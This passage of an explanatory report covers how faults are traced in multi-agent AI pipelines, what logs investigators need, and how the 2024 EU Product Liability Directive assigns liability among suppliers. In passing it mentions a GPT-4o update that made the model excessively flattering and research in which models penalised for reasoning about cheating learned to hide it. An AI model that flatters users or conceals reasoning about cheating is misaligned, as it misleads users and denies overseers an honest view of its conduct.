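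The methods would name a culprit even when no single agent was at fault. Who&When labels a culprit in every log, and the last stage of *BLADE* has to choose one of the recorded steps. *BLADE*'s audit also checks whether each agent used information in the unit the task requires. If the log showed "154 lb" on the form and a task of prescribing 2 mg per kilogram, the audit could find that the form reader dropped the unit or that the calculator used a number in pounds. Either finding would point to the right place to look, but it would treat a gap between two contracts as one agent's error. Du and Chen's language-model judges also named a culprit when no agent was at fault.

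Mert Cemri and colleagues classified the ways teams of language-model agents fail, including failures of design, coordination and verification. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues cite Cemri and colleagues' finding that a large share of failures come from the design of the system and from misalignment between agents, not from the underlying model alone. Bi and colleagues could not use Cemri's data to test AgentScope, because the labels in that data give the type of failure but not the step where it occurred. Who&When labels a step and an agent, but it has no label for a fault in the way the team divides its work.

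Voting in *POIROT* at least allows such a verdict, because the suspects include the workflow itself for the trading firm and the communication channels for the clinic. However, *POIROT* plants faults only in agents, a sensor and a parent, so its experiments don't test whether agents would recognise a bad workflow.

*Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowFixer, which diagnoses and repairs workflows that people assemble from ready-made parts. A language model infers what each part should do from its settings, its connections and the goal of the overall task. In a travel planner, for example, the part that writes the itinerary has to run after the part that gathers travel information, and the result has to fit the user's budget. FlowFixer compares these expectations with the failed run and gives each part a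 suspicion score. The score is higher for parts that violated more expectations and for parts near the start of the workflow.

FlowFixer then looks for a cause in a list of sixteen types. Some concern a single part, such as a badly written prompt. Others concern how the parts are arranged, such as a poor division of the task, an unreasonable dependency between parts, or a missing check on an input. Each type has a matching repair strategy. For a poor division of the task, FlowFixer restructures the workflow, which can mean adding, removing, replacing or reordering parts.

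In case 1, FlowFixer might identify the missing check on the calculator's input. Its strategy for that kind of fault is to validate the format and align the interface between the parts, which is roughly what the hospital needs to do. The hospital could then test the repair on forms in pounds and in kilograms without first agreeing on who was at fault. Ma and colleagues report that FlowFixer repaired 71.3% of the failed workflows in their tests.

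FlowFixer still names one responsible part before it looks for the cause, even when the cause is the arrangement of the parts. Because its expectations come partly from the goal of the whole task, they might require the form reader to return kilograms, although nobody had asked its supplier for that. This does little harm to a repair as long as the new workflow gives the right dose. But if the hospital sent the supplier only the name of the responsible part, the supplier could correctly reply that the form reader had met its specification.

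## Records and legal responsibility among suppliers

The form reader's supplier can show that its product met its specification only if somebody kept the scan, the number the form reader returned and the version that was running. Most ways of explaining a single failure depend on such records. The Mars lander sent no data during its descent, so investigators could name only a probable cause.

### What to record

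For the dosing pipeline, the hospital would need at least the following.

| Record | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Each module's input and output | The scan, the reading of 150 and the dose of 300 mg | Whether the form reader or the calculator introduced the error |
| Versions of models, prompts and code | The form reader's version number | Whether the bug existed that day, and which other patients it affected |
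| Configuration | The checker's limit of 400 mg | Whether somebody had changed the limit |
| Tool results | A dose per kilogram from a lookup tool | Whether an agent misread a right answer or received a wrong one |
| Human overrides | A pharmacist's change to the dose | Whether the patient received what the pipeline prescribed |
| Origin of the data | The patient, form and time behind each number | Whether the 150 belonged to somebody else |

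All the entries for one patient also need a shared identifier, or nobody can match the calculator's log to the form reader's. Finding the fault in case 3 also requires a record of the order of the forms, because the form reader's mistake depended on the previous form.

### A loss with no traceable source

*OOM-RL II* (Liu and Chen, 2026) describes a trading system whose operators knew exactly how much money it had lost but could not find out why. The system, QuantPits, recommends Chinese shares about once a week. Language-model agents wrote most of the changes to its code, while a person directed the work and approved each release. The person who placed the orders could replace a recommended share with another.

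From March to June 2026 the account lost 14.8%, although the CSI 300 index of Chinese shares rose 5.7%. From July to September it gained 15.2% while the index fell 12.5%. The obvious explanation is that market conditions were unfavourable to the model at first, and it recovered when they changed.

That explanation depends on the same model having run throughout. The code history shows four changes in March to how the system loaded or combined its models' predictions, followed by new model settings in May and another way of combining predictions in June. The history gives the dates of the edits but not when each one went live, and no complete record links the recommendations to the versions that produced them. Liu and Chen therefore can't establish that one version ran throughout the loss or that any of the changes caused it, and they can't explain the recovery.

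The other evidence only narrows the possibilities. Adjusted for movements in the index, the account's shortfall from March to June was equivalent to 58% a year. Adjusting for three other properties of the shares as well reduced it to 25%, which was no longer statistically significant, so the kinds of shares the system held may explain part of the loss. Whether the system failed at all depends on the period. In June, about 95% of 5,000 simulated portfolios of randomly ranked shares did better than the account, but over the full year only 1% did as well.

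Liu and Chen define what a set of records can settle. Let h be a complete history of what happened, and let C(h) be the answer that a claim C has in that history. The records identify the answer if

C(h₁) = C(h₂) for all histories h₁ and h₂ that fit the records.

Suppose the hospital kept only the form, which lists a weight of 70 kg, and the final dose of 300 mg. The form reader may have returned 150, which the calculator then doubled, or it may have returned 70 and the calculator malfunctioned. The records therefore can't show whether the form reader was wrong. A log entry showing that it returned 150 would rule out the second possibility.

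Knowing which version ran does not prove what caused the result, because that also depends on what a different version would have done. The hospital can give its calculator a weight of 70 and see what happens, but nobody can rerun the Chinese stock market to test a different version.

For future incidents, Liu and Chen propose linking every recommendation to a run of the program, and every run to fixed copies of its code, settings, model files and inputs. A link to "the latest model" is useless because it will lead to a different model next month. They would also keep separate records of what the software proposed and what people did. In June, an AI reviewer proposed changing a setting that had no effect in the mode the system was using, and the operator skipped the change. Someone who found only the proposal could have spent days investigating a change that nobody made.

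Liu and Chen have not tested whether their scheme improves diagnosis, and their only evidence is their own description of one system. But the gap they found is easy to recognise in any pipeline whose modules change while it is in use.

### What investigators of agent incidents need

A log of messages may not be enough when the system is an agent. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan divide the causes of incidents into system factors (e.g. training and built-in instructions), contextual factors (e.g. the task and the available tools), and cognitive errors (e.g. misunderstanding a request). Investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about its tools.

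One of their examples shows why logs alone may not be enough to locate a fault. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI said that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination. A transcript would show only the flattery, so tracing it to the combination would require a record of how OpenAI built the update.

Records of tool calls help show whether a problem began with the agent or with a tool. Ezell and colleagues imagine a customer-service agent that usually looks up a customer's past orders but gives generic advice when the ordering system refuses the request because of a usage limit. Without a record of the refusal, the agent seems to have ignored the customer's history. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) lists four ways a tool can be involved in an incident: the tool malfunctions, or the agent picks the wrong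 tool, gives it the wrong arguments or uses several tools in the wrong order. Investigators need the actual calls in sequence to tell these apart. The paper also recommends tracking the credentials behind each call so that investigators can tell who authorised it, since an agent may have faithfully carried out a dangerous instruction from a trusted user.

Much of this information never becomes public. Ezell and colleagues note that databases of AI incidents rely on voluntary reports, which usually leave out an agent's written reasoning because it may be sensitive. They want developers and the companies that deploy agents to keep such material and give it to investigators on request. Investigators would still need to read the reasoning carefully, because the paper cites research in which models penalised for reasoning about cheating learned to hide it.

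When a system's modules come from several suppliers, each company may hold only part of the record. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) points out that the company deploying an agent can best log how a tool affects the agent, while the tool's provider can best log what the tool did. Combining their logs could show how a malfunction spreads from one agent to the next. But a supplier has little reason to share a log that may implicate it unless a contract or a court requires it to.

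### The EU Product Liability Directive

In the European Union, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) gives courts that power. It replaces a 1985 law and treats software, including AI systems and cloud software, as a product. Liability does not depend on fault, so a careful manufacturer can still be liable. An injured person has to prove the damage, a defect and the causal link between them.

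A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers what the public at large may expect, given the product's reasonably foreseeable use and the effects of other products likely to be used with it. If the product's purpose is to prevent damage, the court also considers whether it failed to do so. This test differs from every definition of malfunction discussed so far, because a module can be defective even if it meets its specification, and a harmless departure from the specification need not make it defective.

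The manufacturer of the finished product is liable for its defects, including those caused by components it integrated or agreed to. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the component made the product defective. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them.

Component makers have a special defence, which frees them from liability if they prove that the defect in the finished product is attributable to that product's design or to its manufacturer's instructions. Any manufacturer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may exclude this defence.

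### Missing evidence

A claimant who has presented enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The defendant may have to compile or sort what it has into a new document. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets.

The court must presume that a product is defective in any of these situations:

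- The defendant fails to disclose evidence as required.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage. The European Parliament and Council give the example of a glass bottle that explodes.

A further presumption helps claimants when proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity. They then need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. Someone injured by an AI system does not have to explain how the system works to show that proof is excessively difficult. The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions.

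The first presumption would probably not apply to a company that never kept logs, because the duty to disclose covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. But the second presumption can apply if the law required the product to be able to keep logs.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to generate logs, which providers and users must keep for at least six months. As passed in 2024, the act applied these duties from August 2026 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A supplier has to check which dates are in force before deciding that it has no duty to log.

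### Where the new rules apply

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. It covers products that first reach the market or enter service after that date, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports a correction that moves the start of coverage one day earlier. Products already on the market stay under the old rules.

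At least four of the 27 EU states had put the directive into national law by early December. Reed Smith lists Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania, and A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that Germany published its act on 27 October. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) gives a lower count, treating Lithuania as unfinished, although the country's parliament adopted the act in June. Sweden's proposed law would take effect on 1 January 2027, after the deadline, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). A directive does not generally bind private companies until a state has put it into national law, so patients in late states may at first have to rely on older rules.

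National versions of the Directive also differ. Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from the test for difficulty of proof, which would make the presumption easier to obtain. Reed Smith doubts that the Directive clearly allows this.

Germany's courts will be able to order disclosure from suppliers that are not being sued. A supplier's refusal does not trigger a presumption of defect, and the supplier can withhold its own trade secrets. At a hearing described in Deutscher Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026), the law professor Gerhard Wagner doubted that a national parliament could add such a rule. However, the Directive's preamble lists disclosure by third parties among the matters the Directive leaves unregulated, which seems to favour the German rule.

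### The patient's claim

Suppose three companies supply the form reader, the calculator and the checker, and a fourth, the integrator, connects them and sells the pipeline to a hospital in the EU. No court had applied the new rules by early December 2026, so the conclusions below are inferences from their text.

| Case | Probable defect | Integrator | Form reader's supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: pounds treated as kilograms | The pipeline has no way to handle units | Probably liable | Probably not liable |
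| 2: 70 read as 170 | The pipeline relies on one reading despite a known error rate | Probably liable | Uncertain |
| 3: previous patient's weight | The form reader's bug | Liable | Liable |

In every case the patient can sue the integrator and treat the pipeline as one product. The patient has to show that the pipeline prescribed more than twice the right dose and that the overdose caused the injury, but doesn't need to know that the pipeline contains a form reader. A court might even accept the dose as an obvious malfunction of the pipeline, whatever each module did.

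The integrator's best argument in case 1 is that European hospitals normally weigh patients in kilograms, so a form in pounds was not a foreseeable use. This argument would be weak if the integrator had seen the hospital's forms or also sold the pipeline in the United States. Blaming the nurse who wrote "154 lb" would not help, because a third party's contribution does not reduce liability for a defective product.

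In case 2, the integrator might point out that the form reader's contract allows errors on 1% of forms. But the patient never agreed to that contract, and the public may well expect a dosing system not to rely on a single reading that is wrong so often. The integrator could hardly claim that nobody could have discovered the problem, since the contract stated the error rate.

The checker's supplier could be liable even though its product released all three doses as its contract required, because the checker's purpose was to prevent overdoses. A court could consider the checker defective if the supplier chose the 400 mg limit. If the integrator chose it, the supplier could rely on the defence that it followed the integrator's instructions.

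### The suppliers' dispute

After paying the patient, the integrator can try to recover the money from any other company that is liable. Unlike the patient, the integrator has to show which component was defective.

In case 3, a log entry showing the 150 would be strong evidence against the form reader's supplier. Without that entry, the supplier could blame the calculator, and the integrator would have paid for a defect it could not trace.

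In case 1, the form reader's supplier can argue that leaving out the unit was part of the pipeline's design, and the calculator's supplier can argue the same about assuming kilograms. The integrator would then bear the whole loss, unless a contract made someone else responsible for units. In case 2, one wrong reading does not prove a breach of contract, so the integrator would need correct weights for 1,000 or more forms to prove one.

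The Directive contains no formula for dividing compensation costs among suppliers and leaves that to national law, so suppliers could agree on a method such as the causal shares that Aryan and colleagues calculate. They can also agree that an integrator will not claim against a small software company. These agreements cannot reduce the patient's compensation.

Matheson advises makers of medical software to establish who can change each safety-critical part, who reviews its performance and who decides when it needs correcting. Their contracts should also give them access to the information needed to investigate a problem. That access may be worth more to an integrator than a supplier's promise to pay, because the promise is hard to enforce without evidence.

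### When many companies contribute

People often worry that nobody will be held responsible for the results of a system with many contributors. In case 1, each of the three suppliers can show that it met its contract, and the integrator can say that it relied on those contracts. If liability required someone to have broken a specification, the patient would receive no compensation.

The Directive avoids this outcome by making the manufacturer of the whole product liable for any defect in it, including defects in components. This works well for the patient in all three cases and is reasonably fair to the integrator, which chose the modules, could test them together and can include the risk in its price. But it may be harsh on an integrator that has no access to a supplier's model and no records to help it recover its costs.

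This answer also works only if there is an integrator. If the hospital bought the modules separately and connected them itself, it might count as the manufacturer, because the definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. An agent that can use outside tools is harder to classify. Its maker does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible, so the maker might not be liable for a faulty tool that the hospital added. The patient might then have to sue the tool's supplier, which again requires identifying the faulty module.

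The Directive compensates people for death, injury, and damage to property or data, but not for purely financial losses like those of the trading account. Micallef Grimaud (2026) explains in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* that the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers were still divided over reviving such rules in October 2026. Until they agree, people with other kinds of loss depend mainly on national law, which often requires them to prove that somebody was at fault.
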